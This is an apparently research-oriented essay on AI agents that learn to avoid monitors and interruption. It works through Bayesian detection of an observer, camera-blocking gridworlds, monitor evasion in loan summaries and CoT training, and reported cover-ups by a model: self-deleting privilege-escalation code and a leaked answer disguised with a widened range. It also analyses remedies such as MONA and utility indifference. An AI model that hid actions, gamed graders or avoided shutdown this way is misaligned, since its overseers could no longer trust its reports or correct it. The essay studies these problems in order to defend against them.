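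Telling the models that their reasoning was private may have had a similar effect. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) contrasts having no concept of an observer with being told that nobody is watching. A person who is told this can wonder whether it is true or part of a test. The promise of privacy may therefore have given the models the idea of a monitor before the first block. Researchers could check this by telling some models nothing about privacy and by blocking others at random.

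The experiment and the story also differ in what counts as success for the agent. Soares describes an AI that avoids review without ever identifying the reviewer, while *Noticing the Watcher* reports that models identified the monitor but failed to avoid it. Counting stated beliefs and intentions would miss an agent like the one Soares describes, because it would have none to state.

### From an obstacle to an observer

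A single block is weak evidence of a monitor, since software often fails for dull reasons. *Opening the Box Changes the Cat* (2026) describes how such evidence can build up, using a likelihood ratio. This compares how probable an event would be if there were a monitor with how probable it would be if there were none. By Bayes' rule, each new event changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(event if monitored) / P(event if not monitored)

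Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that something is reading its reasoning. When it writes about its side task, 60% of episodes would be stopped if there were a monitor, and ordinary faults would stop 20% if there weren't. Each stopped episode multiplies the odds of a monitor by 0.6 / 0.2, or 3, and each one that goes through multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.8, or one half. Four stopped episodes in a row raise the probability of a monitor from 1% to about 45%, and seven raise it to about 96%. If ordinary faults alone stopped 60% of these episodes, neither outcome would change the odds, and the model would learn nothing about whether it was monitored.

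A model can learn the most from blocks that are hard to explain as faults. If it takes the same actions in two episodes and only the one with suspicious reasoning ends early, a broken connection is an unlikely cause, and the evidence suggests that something with access to the reasoning ended the episode.

A model may conclude that a monitor exists without writing this down. *Opening the Box Changes the Cat* distinguishes a model's belief that a monitor exists from the probability that the model will express that belief in its reasoning. Researchers who count only what a model writes may therefore underestimate how often it notices a monitor. A model may also notice a monitor and carry on as before, as most of those in *Noticing the Watcher* apparently did.

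The AI in Soares's story records in its diagram how carefully each operator checks, and it can use those numbers to predict a delay, but it never connects them with anyone reading its work. An agent that has learned only about an obstacle can predict what will happen in situations like those it has met, while one that has learned about an observer can also predict what will happen when the observer's position changes. For example, a cleaning robot that has learned only that noise leads to a halt will expect a halt whenever it is noisy. If it makes the same noise on the first night the guard is away but doesn't expect a halt, it has learned that somebody was listening.

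## How to tell stealth from deliberate deception

A robot may know that the guard is listening and still aim only to finish its shift, without considering what he believes. To decide whether it keeps quiet in order to mislead him, an investigator needs a definition of intention and a way to check whether the robot's behaviour meets it.

### A definition of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by what an agent would do if the outcome were assured. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good, were it guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose a man burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys a neighbour's car. If the insurer were certain to pay him anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends the payment. If the car were certain to burn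 anyway, he would still light the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knows that he will.

Let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ another policy it could follow, and U its utility, a number that measures how well things go by its own standards. The agent intends the outcome O if, for some π′,

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, O fixed]

The left side is the average utility of what the agent does. The right side is the average utility of the alternative if O turns out as it would have under π. O must also be the smallest set of outcomes that satisfies the inequality, which excludes side effects such as the burnt car.

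O can contain more than one outcome because an agent may have several reasons for acting, each of them sufficient. A robot might keep quiet both to avoid the guard and to save its battery. If only one of these outcomes were guaranteed, it would still keep quiet for the sake of the other, so the definition considers what it would do if both were guaranteed. The definition also excludes outcomes that the agent gets by luck. A program that recommends videos doesn't intend the viewing time it gains when a user falls asleep with the app running, because it did nothing to cause that.

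What an agent intends depends on how it models the world. In a well-known philosophical example used by Ward and colleagues, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. Similarly, a robot that treats the guard as a tripwire cannot intend to give him a false belief, although its silence may give him one.

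An AI system's picture of the world is hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. The investigator changes the environment to guarantee the outcome, then checks whether the agent's policy changes. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always chooses the best policy after any such change and departs from the alternative only when it gains by doing so.

They apply this to a video game where the player runs through a level to collect a coin. Researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end when a coin was in front of it.

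### Two robots that block a camera

In *MONA*, a paper on a training method against reward hacking, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Armstrong's model of a robot that blocks a camera to avoid being switched off. In their version, the robot earns 1 for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, or after 50 moves. The robot can lose at most 0.5 by moving, so it scores higher by blocking the camera whenever there is time to deliver both boxes.

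One robot was a planner like Armstrong's, and it too blocked the camera once it could look far enough ahead. Neural networks trained by trial and error with PPO, a policy-gradient method, also converged on blocking the camera over ten runs. This is much better evidence that trial and error can find the strategy than the earlier DQN demonstration was.

Suppose the planner can deliver one box in plain view in 5 moves and earn 0.95, or block the camera and deliver both in 15 moves and earn 1.85. Delivering both without blocking the camera would take only 12 moves and earn 1.88, but the camera would end the episode after the first box. If the episode were certain to continue, the planner would choose the 12-move plan and leave the camera alone. By the definition of intention, it therefore blocks the camera in order to keep running. Ward and colleagues reach the same conclusion about an imagined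 robot that resists being switched off because it couldn't otherwise fetch coffee.

But the planner doesn't intend to deceive. The camera is connected to a simple program that checks for a box, and neither has beliefs. If a person watched the camera's picture instead and pressed the button on seeing a box, they would wrongly believe that no box had gone in, but the planner's calculation would be the same.

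The trained network probably intends neither stealth nor deception. If it sees only the positions of the robot and the boxes, disconnecting the camera does not change its input, so it will keep blocking the camera. With more training, it could learn to take the shorter route. The definition therefore gives different results for the finished network, which does not adapt, and for the network together with its training process, which does.

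Avoiding interruption on purpose is different from deceiving on purpose, even when the interruption would come from another agent. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) describes a game between a defender, who is usually strong but sometimes weak, and an attacker who cannot tell which. The attacker attacks only defenders who retreat, so the defender's best policy is to stand firm even when weak, which makes it look strong. A weak defender would retreat if the attacker were certain not to attack, so it stands firm with the intention of preventing an attack. That alone doesn't show that the defender represents what the attacker believes, since it could have learned only that standing firm keeps attackers away.

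### Four tests

An investigator can tell stealth from deliberate deception by changing one feature of the agent's situation at a time. The agent's first response matters because an agent that is still learning will eventually adapt to almost any change. The agent also has to be able to notice the change.

The table gives predictions for a robot that quietly breaks furniture. The fixed trait is passive deception, the habit is conditioned deception, and the deliberate deceiver acts at the tactical level. The planner predicts halts but has no model of anyone's beliefs.

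| Change | Fixed trait | Habit | Planner | Deliberate deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The observer visibly leaves | Stays quiet | Stays quiet, unless the observer's presence was a cue in training | Makes noise if its model links halts to the observer | Makes noise |
| The observer already knows about the damage | Stays quiet | Stays quiet | Stays quiet until the pattern of halts changes | Stops hiding it, or tries another story |
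| Interruption costs the agent nothing | Stays quiet | Stays quiet | Makes noise | Makes noise, if avoiding interruption was its only reason |
| An unfamiliar observer arrives | Stays quiet | Keeps the old habit | Adapts if its model covers the new observer | Adapts to what the new observer can perceive and will infer |

A change in behaviour when the observer is removed is weak evidence of deliberate deception. In Langlois and Everitt's experiment, even an agent that consisted of nine numbers behaved well only where its supervisor looked. Making interruption harmless to the agent's goal can show whether it was avoiding interruption on purpose. But this test can't distinguish an agent that only planned to avoid interruption from one that meant to deceive, since both may lose their reason to avoid detection.

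A more informative test is to change what the observer believes. Smith and colleagues suggest this for the dog that whines at the door to get into the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it is probably following a habit. The equivalent test for the robot is to let it learn that the guard has been told to expect crashing sounds from the street. A deceiver could work out at once that the guard will no longer draw the right conclusion from a crash, but a planner that has learned only that noise precedes a halt has no basis for predicting any difference.

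Even this test can mislead. A dog may have learned that whining fails when its owner frowns, without any idea of what the owner believes. It helps to change the observer's belief in a way the agent has never encountered, so that it can't rely on a learned response. The investigator must also reveal only the observer's belief to the agent. If the robot hears that the guard "won't stop you tonight", it learns what the guard will do, and the planner will change its behaviour too.

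Ward and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried their behavioural test on GPT-4, now an old model. A user asked it to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the added sentence may have changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. The sentence was meant only to establish that the user already had the knowledge, but it changed other things too. Telling a model that its monitor is off carries the same risk, because it also tells the model that there is a monitor.

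### The biased loan summaries

Farquhar and colleagues accidentally ran one of these tests in the loan-application experiment that Smith and colleagues find hard to classify. The monitor deducted up to 1 point if a summary revealed the applicant's nationality. The model made a decision from the summary alone, earning 1 point if the decision matched the correct answer in the data and losing 1 point if it did not.

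In the biased data, nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore score at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher, although the monitor deducted less than 0.002 points on average.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether nationality was causing the decisions by changing only the nationality on each application. The model's score dropped sharply. The model slanted its summaries against disfavoured applicants partly by dwelling on information missing from the form.

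The penalty may not have taught the model to hide its bias. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and slanted its summaries. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training, and that this reluctance affected what it learned.

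If the model leaves nationality out even when mentioning it would be rewarded, it probably wasn't doing so to avoid the penalty in the other runs either. Training seems to have kept the slanted wording because it carried useful information to the decision step, and the monitor's failure to detect the bias was a by-product. Artiga and Paternotte hold that a deceptive trait must have the function of misinforming someone, so on their account the summaries would be biased but not deceptive. However, a single accidental run is weak evidence for so strong a conclusion.

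The slant in the summaries also became more specialised during training. Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model and let it decide. Early in training, the untrained copy earned nearly as much reward as the trained model, so the wording would probably have swayed any reader. By the end, it earned only about half as much, because the trained model had become better at reading its own hints. Although this looks like an agreed code, reward can produce it gradually if small improvements in writing and reading the hints each earn a little more.

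None of this shows whether the slant was a plan or a reflex, since changing the nationality would affect the decisions either way. A better test would be to tell the model, before it wrote the summary, that somebody else had already decided on the loan. A model that slanted its summaries to influence the decision would then have no reason to slant them, whereas a reflex would persist. The model's written reasoning doesn't help, because the monitor read everything the model wrote and the summaries contain no stated plan.

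### Why beliefs and goals are hard to establish

The tests assume that investigators know what a model believes about its situation. Smith and colleagues doubt that they do, and their case studies show several ways to misjudge those beliefs.

The model may think the situation is fictional. A widely used honesty test casts the model as a secret agent who has to answer the President's questions about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the President, but it wrote the scene like a novelist, describing its posture and unwavering eyes. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would likely write such a prompt, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Like an actor saying false things on stage, the model may not have been trying to fool anyone.

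A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. But in the secret-agent scenes, asking the model to stop role-playing nearly always brought back its real identity. Gemini may therefore have sincerely believed that it was Qwen, rather than lying about it.

Sometimes the model is only following awkward instructions. In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the correct answer will help build a weapon, and demands a one-letter answer. Google's Gemma 3 gave a wrong letter, as if to mislead the user, but often went on to explain that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think it was probably looking for a compromise between refusing and obeying the format. They also allow that it may have wanted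 to deceive the user but been unable to hide it.

Conversation is a particularly poor source of evidence about intentions. The best evidence that someone is lying is that their actions contradict their words. A chatbot that only talks can contradict itself, but the contradiction doesn't reveal which statement it believed. An agent that edits files and runs programs takes actions that researchers can compare with its words, which is one reason Smith and colleagues favour studying reward hacking in realistic agents. They don't regard the problem as hopeless, since researchers have identified strategic deception in intelligent animals.

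### Written reasoning and internal signals

The simplest evidence that a model intends to deceive is a written plan to do so. Smith and colleagues accept that when a model's reasoning contains such a plan, it is usually clear that its behaviour should be labelled deceptive. They note that the most sophisticated deception they know of in language models still depended on written reasoning. But if researchers rely only on what models write, they will label any deception that a model doesn't write down as honest behaviour, and a detector they test on those labels may learn to recognise only the written kind.

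Developers have also begun to examine models' internal activity. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into "features", patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept, such as concealment. They also used an activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Its descriptions can include made-up details, so Anthropic gives more weight to ideas that appear repeatedly.

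A model's written reasoning can leave out some of what it is considering. In a small number of training episodes, Anthropic found signs that the model was considering how a grader would score its work, although it wrote nothing about this. In one case, it was apparently considering how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions.

Internal signals can also help when the text fits more than one explanation. In one session, an early version of the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have, and designed that code to delete itself afterwards. According to a comment in the code, the deletion would keep later file comparisons tidy, which is a plausible reason. But a feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active as the model wrote the line that activated the exploit, and the verbaliser described the deletion as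 "cleanup to avoid detection".

Another session shows why such a signal is not proof. A safety program stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script. The model left the setting out, but added a way for the user to switch it on and explained how in a comment. Features for secrecy and evasion were active as it wrote this. However, the verbaliser's descriptions suggest that the model considered the workaround legitimate, and the comment disclosed it to the user. Anthropic concludes that the features reflected the model getting round a check, but did not show that it thought this was wrong.

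An active feature for wrongdoing may help drive an action or help hold it back. Anthropic's researchers strengthened a feature for unsafe code in a model that was searching a computer's memory for passwords it had not been given. The model searched less, because it more often recognised the danger and refused. Weakening the same feature also reduced the searching, apparently because the model no longer came up with the idea.

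A model may also be deceptive even if a detector finds no signal of deception. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often makes a certain kind of attack. An opponent can learn to expect the attack, even though the program may contain no representation of it, because it chooses each move through a fresh search. Deception could likewise be a regular pattern in a model's behavior without a single internal cause that a detector could find.

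Anthropic concludes from the internal evidence that early versions of Mythos Preview knew they were being deceptive when they covered up rule violations. This conclusion seems reasonable for the self-deleting code, since the action and two kinds of internal evidence support it. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million sessions with its coding tool, and none in the final version of the model. Anthropic believes the model was trying to finish its tasks by unwanted means rather than pursuing a hidden goal.

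It is less clear that reward taught the model to conceal things. Anthropic cut off transcripts of misconduct just before the bad action, then had both the final model and a version from before this later training continue them. The final model cheated on tasks more often than the earlier version but concealed or deceived slightly less often. The tendency to conceal may therefore have come from the model's initial training text. However, the earlier part of each transcript may already have made both models more likely to misbehave, which limits what the comparison can show.

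### Testing the case of the leaked answer

The strongest evidence for deliberate deception in Anthropic's system card began with an accident. The answer to one task was stored in a database, and the instructions barred an early version of Mythos Preview from looking at those entries. The model later ran a search to fix an unrelated problem, but the search was too broad and returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became active once the result came back.

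The model submitted the leaked figure and did not mention the leak. It also gave a wider uncertainty range than it needed, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion were active at that point. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes what appears to be the same episode slightly differently, saying that the model tried to solve the problem independently and made sure its answer was not too accurate.

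The model wrote that it widened the range because of how a narrow one would look. It would have had no reason to do this if readers were certain not to suspect anything, so it intended to affect their state of mind by keeping them from becoming suspicious. This episode is therefore a much better example of deliberate deception than the loan summaries, where the model stated no motive and kept omitting the information even when doing so reduced its reward.

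There is still another possible explanation. The model may have picked up from its training that implausibly exact answers get rejected, and treated plausibility as a filter to pass, much as the planner treats the guard as a tripwire. The tests in the table would help to decide:

- If nobody will read the range, because a program checks only the main figure, a deceiver has no reason to widen it. A model acting from habit would widen it anyway.
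- If the reader already knows about the leak, a deceiver should drop the pretence or offer an excuse. A model that is only trying to pass a plausibility filter would still widen the range.
- If a suspicious answer has no consequences, both the deceiver and the filter-passer lose their reason to widen it, unless the deceiver also cares what the reader thinks.
- If the reviewer will look at the search log instead of the answer, a deceiver should turn its attention to the log.

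Anthropic's method of cutting off a transcript and continuing it many times would suit these tests. Researchers could add one of the changes to the transcript and compare the results. Suppose the model widened the range in 80 of 100 ordinary continuations. If it still did so in 75 of 100 after learning that the reader knew about the leak, a habit or a filter would be the better explanation. If the number fell to 10, the behavior probably depended on the reader's belief.

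The main difficulty is that the model may recognise the edited transcript as a test and so not believe that the observer has left. Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, but in only 7 of about 2,700 model turns from real coding sessions. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that tests and real use could largely be distinguished using the internal activity of a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, though this difference had so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

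Researchers can try to get around this by reducing the model's suspicion directly. Anthropic did this in an early version of Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal patterns associated with being tested or monitored. The model became more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions, but its deception scores rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. This is some evidence that a belief that it was being observed wasn't what had kept the model from deceiving. It doesn't explain the cover-ups, which came from real coding sessions, where the model rarely showed any sign of suspecting a test.

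## What removes the incentive to stay unnoticed

The owner can remove the robot's reason to be quiet without finding out whether it means to deceive the guard. The robot benefits from being quiet because stops reduce its reward, so the owner could eliminate that loss. The owner could also change how far into the future rewards count in the robot's training, or what happens when the guard can't see or hear.

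### Compensating the agent for being stopped

Q-learning and Safe Sarsa ignore interruptions, so the agent has no incentive to seek or avoid them, but this doesn't work when the agent can predict that it will be stopped. Designers would have to change that agent's objective to make it indifferent to being stopped.

Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia-style article, describes an agent that has one goal while it runs and another once someone presses a button. The designers want it to keep the button working, and neither to prevent a press nor to cause one. Suppose the robot's normal goal is to clean and its shutdown goal is to park safely. A shift of noisy cleaning is worth 40, a shift of quiet cleaning 30, and parking 5. If the robot is noisy, the guard presses the button at the start of half its shifts. If it is quiet, he never does. Noisy cleaning is then worth

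0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 5 = 22.5

so the robot does better to be quiet. If parking were worth 50 instead, it would do better to make noise until the guard stopped it.

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed, adds a compensation term θ to the value of every outcome that follows a press:

θ = best expected value under the normal goal − best expected value under the shutdown goal

In the example, θ is 40 − 5 = 35. A stop is now worth 5 + 35 = 40, the same as carrying on, so noisy cleaning is worth 40 however often the guard presses the button. Quiet cleaning is still worth 30, so the robot has no reason to prefer it. Once stopped, the robot still prefers good parking to bad parking, because adding the same number to every outcome doesn't change their order.

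The designers can't fix θ in advance. Near the end of the shift, the remaining cleaning might be worth only 4. A robot that still received 35 for being stopped would value a stop at 40 and try to provoke one. The agent therefore has to recalculate θ as its prospects change. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein found a flaw in this approach.

The flaw comes from the minus sign in front of the shutdown goal. Suppose a shortcut raises the value of cleaning from 40 to 41 but wears out the robot's brakes, so that stopping would end in a crash worth −100. The new θ is 41 − (−100) = 141, and a stop is worth −100 + 141 = 41. The compensation cancels the crash's −100, so the robot takes the shortcut. It behaves as if the shutdown goal didn't exist, and if it could rewrite its own program, it would have no reason to keep its shutdown function. Designers could instead have the robot ignore future changes to θ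 when it plans, but it would then disapprove of its later self for using a different value.

Another proposal has the agent treat the chance that the button is pressed as fixed, say at 25%, so that it sees no point in trying to change it. Arbital explains how this goes wrong if the agent can press the button itself. The agent could buy a lottery ticket and commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses. The button then stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, and because the agent gives the unpressed cases a fixed weight of 75%, it acts as if the ticket had a 75% chance of winning.

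In an essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky writes that MIRI's researchers tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would allow its own shutdown without trying to cause it. A reader of the Arbital article objected that indifference treats only a symptom. An agent that was suitably unsure of its own goals, or that adopted its users' wishes about shutdown, might accept being stopped without compensation. That seems a better aim, but the reader expected it to work only if researchers could solve the rest of the control problem.

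Even perfect compensation only makes up for what the robot loses by being stopped. If the owner scores rooms from the corridor, the robot can still raise its score by hiding dust under the rug.

### Rewarding a forecast instead of the result

An agent that cares only about its next reward loses nothing when someone cuts off the later ones. But such an agent would be of little use, since a robot has to drive down an unrewarding corridor to reach a dirty room. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to keep the short horizon without losing the corridor. The agent learns to choose the action that maximises

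immediate reward + overseer's forecast

The forecast is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Training credits the action with these two amounts and nothing that happens later. If the owner thinks entering the corridor is worth 8, the robot receives 8 for entering it, even if it then cleans no rooms.

In the camera model, ordinary reinforcement learning gives the push that blocks the camera some of the credit for the second box. Under MONA, that push earns −0.01 for the move, plus the overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. If the overseer sees no use in leaving a box there, training gives the agent no incentive to make the push, even if the overseer doesn't recognise it as sabotage. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence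 the overseer's current forecast, for example by making the action look more useful than it is.

They tested MONA on Camera Dropbox, their version of Armstrong's grid. To simulate a good overseer, they calculated the best policy for a reward of 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. They then used the value of each position under that policy as the forecast. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took exact figures for the neural networks from the data they released and also tried a less perfect overseer:

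| Training | Blocks the camera to deliver both boxes | Delivers one box, as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal forecasts | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned forecasts (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Two further experiments support the explanation that the short horizon removes the incentive. When Farquhar and colleagues gave a planner the same ideal forecasts but let it look further ahead, it became more likely to block the camera. They also started MONA from a network that always blocked the camera. The network unlearned the habit in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch, so MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering the trick.

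The ideal forecasts came from a policy that already knew what the designers wanted. Real overseers know less, so the quality of the forecast matters. In the planner experiments, when random errors were added to the forecasts, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, though some horizons still gave good results without any blocking. Heath replaced the ideal forecasts with two simple classifiers, which estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended behaviour or to cheating. The best run never cheated, but it rarely finished the task. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiment, and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The run is therefore weak evidence that learned forecasts are safe.

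### What the short horizon costs

MONA agents will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinarily trained agents, because they don't learn strategies whose benefits the overseer can't foresee. Some of those strategies are good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have predicted a poor result from that move.

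The loss need not make the agent worse at its real task. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. On a task that asked for a sorted list, the model trained in the ordinary way wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests that the researchers had held back.

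If the overseer can forecast exactly how well a given expert would do after each action, an agent that maximises the MONA objective is guaranteed to do at least as well as that expert. It can do better, because it picks the best action at every step and the expert may not.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough to judge, which becomes harder as agents do more per step.

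The overseer must also keep results out of the forecast. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the outcome as the forecast, the hidden bias returned. A prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders might notice that a summary contains hints of nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and raise the forecast without telling the overseer why.

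In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because monitoring could still catch most cheating and the harm was limited. Their advice depended on how capable those systems were, and agents have since become much more capable.

### Stopping when the view is blocked

Gwern suggested a simpler fix in reply to Armstrong's original post. The program that switches the robot off when a box enters the hole should also switch it off when something blocks the camera's line of sight. The robot then gains nothing by blocking the camera with a box. The fix also works on Armstrong's version in which a second agent only names boxes, because the program switches the robot off however the view came to be blocked.

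The rule makes the task a little harder. The camera looks along the bottom row, so a box the robot pushes along that row towards the hole blocks the view. The robot would have to bring every box down the column above the hole instead.

A bigger problem is defining a blocked view. On a small grid, the designers can list every position that obstructs the camera. In a building, a robot might turn the camera to the wall or switch off the lights, and the designers could add rules for both. But if the robot put a photograph of an empty floor in front of the lens, the camera's view would look normal, so a check for obstructions might miss the photograph.

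The rule is also a new kind of interruption, which the robot may learn to avoid. Suppose it can earn 0.95 by delivering one box in plain view, or 1.85 by hiding the hole in some new way and delivering two. If the program recognises the trick, it stops the robot after ten moves with nothing delivered, for a score of −0.10. When the trick works with probability q, it pays if

1.85q − 0.10(1 − q) > 0.95

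which means q must be above about 54%. The rule therefore deters tricks that the program will probably recognise, but a robot that finds a reliable one has as much to gain as before.

Designers can cover more cases by requiring evidence that the camera's view is clear. For instance, they could put a blinking light beside the hole and stop the robot whenever the camera fails to pick up the right pattern. This would catch the wall, the darkness and the photograph without a separate rule for each. The robot could still copy the pattern if it learned to predict it, and any fault in the light would stop the robot even when its view was clear.

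### The dispute over training on detectors

Developers who have a program that detects misconduct could use its verdicts as part of the reward. In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad ones that are harder to detect. Wentworth makes the same objection to training on people's ratings of a model's answers. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves resistant bacteria behind.

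A reader of *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* objected that Wentworth treats success as all or nothing, when training on ratings fixes some problems and hides others, and so might still do enough good to matter. Wentworth answered that companies will fix visible problems anyway because customers complain about them, so safety researchers add nothing by working on the method. That argument concerns how researchers should spend their time and doesn't show that the training does more harm than good.

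Neel Nanda, who worked with Smith on deception detectors, defends research on training with model internals in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. All training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. By convention, developers train on a model's behaviour but not on its written reasoning, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to avoid training on its internal activity. Training tends to produce the easiest change that raises the reward, so a detector only needs to be harder to fool than the good behaviour is to learn.

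Bronson Schoen replied that it is important to keep a detector that developers haven't trained against. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning, and those who train on its reasoning can still check its internal activity. If they train on the internal activity and the bad signs disappear, they may have nothing left to check. Nanda answered that there are many ways to examine a model's internals, and that training against one may leave others intact. He also doubts that these tools are reliable enough yet for their loss to matter much.

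*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) describes experiments in which OpenAI trained a coding model against a monitor that read its chain of thought (CoT). The model learned to cheat without saying so in its reasoning. But the monitor couldn't see the model's actions. Josh Levy, commenting on the work, argued that this made hiding the intention the easiest way to avoid the penalty, and that a monitor with a full view might have made honest work easier.

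Anthropic trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to plant hidden flaws in code without alerting its monitors. The model used its reasoning to design subtler flaws when a monitor checked only the code, and to argue that the flaws were harmless when the monitor also read the reasoning. Its reasoning no longer helped it succeed when it faced both monitors at once. This suggests that different kinds of monitors are harder to evade when used together, although a stronger model might evade them.

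Cundy and Gleave's experiments produced both honest and evasive models, depending on the detector and the training method, so training on a detector doesn't always teach evasion. But when the detector stops flagging a model, the developer needs other evidence to tell whether the model has become honest or evasive.

### Keeping some detectors for checking

A compromise is to train on some detectors and use the rest only to check the finished model. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* supports this with an example from Matt MacDermott. Suppose a developer has many ideas for training an AI, and only 10% of them produce an aligned one, meaning one that wants what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones, but an AI in training can easily learn to get round it. If the developer trains on the test, every AI passes and the chance that the result is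 aligned remains about 10%. If the developer discards every AI that fails, the chance that one which passes is aligned is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

About 18% of the AIs pass, so the developer would need to train between five and six on average to get one that does. Passing a second test that was equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes would raise the chance that the AI is aligned from 50% to 90%. If the second test made exactly the same mistakes as the first, the chance would stay at 50%. If only 1% of the ideas worked and aligned AIs were only twice as likely as others to pass, the chance after one test would be about 2%.

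Checking can also become a form of training if a developer keeps adjusting the same model until it passes, because this gradually selects for whatever the test misses. MacDermott's calculation assumes that the developer tries a new idea each time instead.

Nanda suggests that developers could train a model against a fixed probe of its internal activity, then build a new probe to check the finished model. Nanda worries more about updating the probe throughout training, because that would push the model to become hard to read for any probe of that kind. Updating it might make the training more effective but leave developers less able to check the model. Nanda presents these ideas as guesses that researchers should test.

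Developers can also shape a model's behaviour without detecting each fault. In inoculation prompting, they ask for bad behaviour in the training prompts. The model then tends to connect the behaviour with the request and is less likely to show it when nobody asks. This method has no detector for the model to evade, but it encourages misconduct during training.

### Whether the remedy depends on intent

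Changing the reward or the learning rule can keep training from strengthening avoidance, whatever the agent intends. Langlois and Everitt's policy, which consisted of only nine numbers, gained from avoidance because of how its training counted reward. An agent that reasoned about its supervisor's beliefs would gain for the same reason. But neither change removes an aim that the agent got elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a strong "character" might cheat even if its reinforcement learning never rewarded cheating. Anthropic's comparison suggests that Claude Mythos Preview's tendency to conceal things may have come from its initial training text. If so, a better reward in later training might not remove it.

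Utility indifference changes the agent's goals, so in principle it would also work on an agent that plans to deceive its overseer in order to keep running. It wouldn't help if the agent had another reason to deceive, such as wanting a good review.

Honesty training assumes that the agent knows something and is misrepresenting or withholding it. It would suit the leaked-answer case, where Mythos Preview wrote about how its result would look. It would do little for a robot that is quiet out of habit. If the robot has no record of the furniture it broke, it can truthfully say that it knows of no damage. A planner that treats the guard as a tripwire could follow a rule against creating false beliefs and still avoid noise, because its plan doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. Detectors of deceptive thoughts would also do little in these two cases.

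A detector that developers have kept out of training is more reliable against habits than against deliberate deception. A habit formed in training isn't adapted to a check that wasn't used there, although it may escape detection by luck. An agent that understands its situation could guess that such a check exists and behave well whenever it suspects one. Random checks make this strategy less effective.
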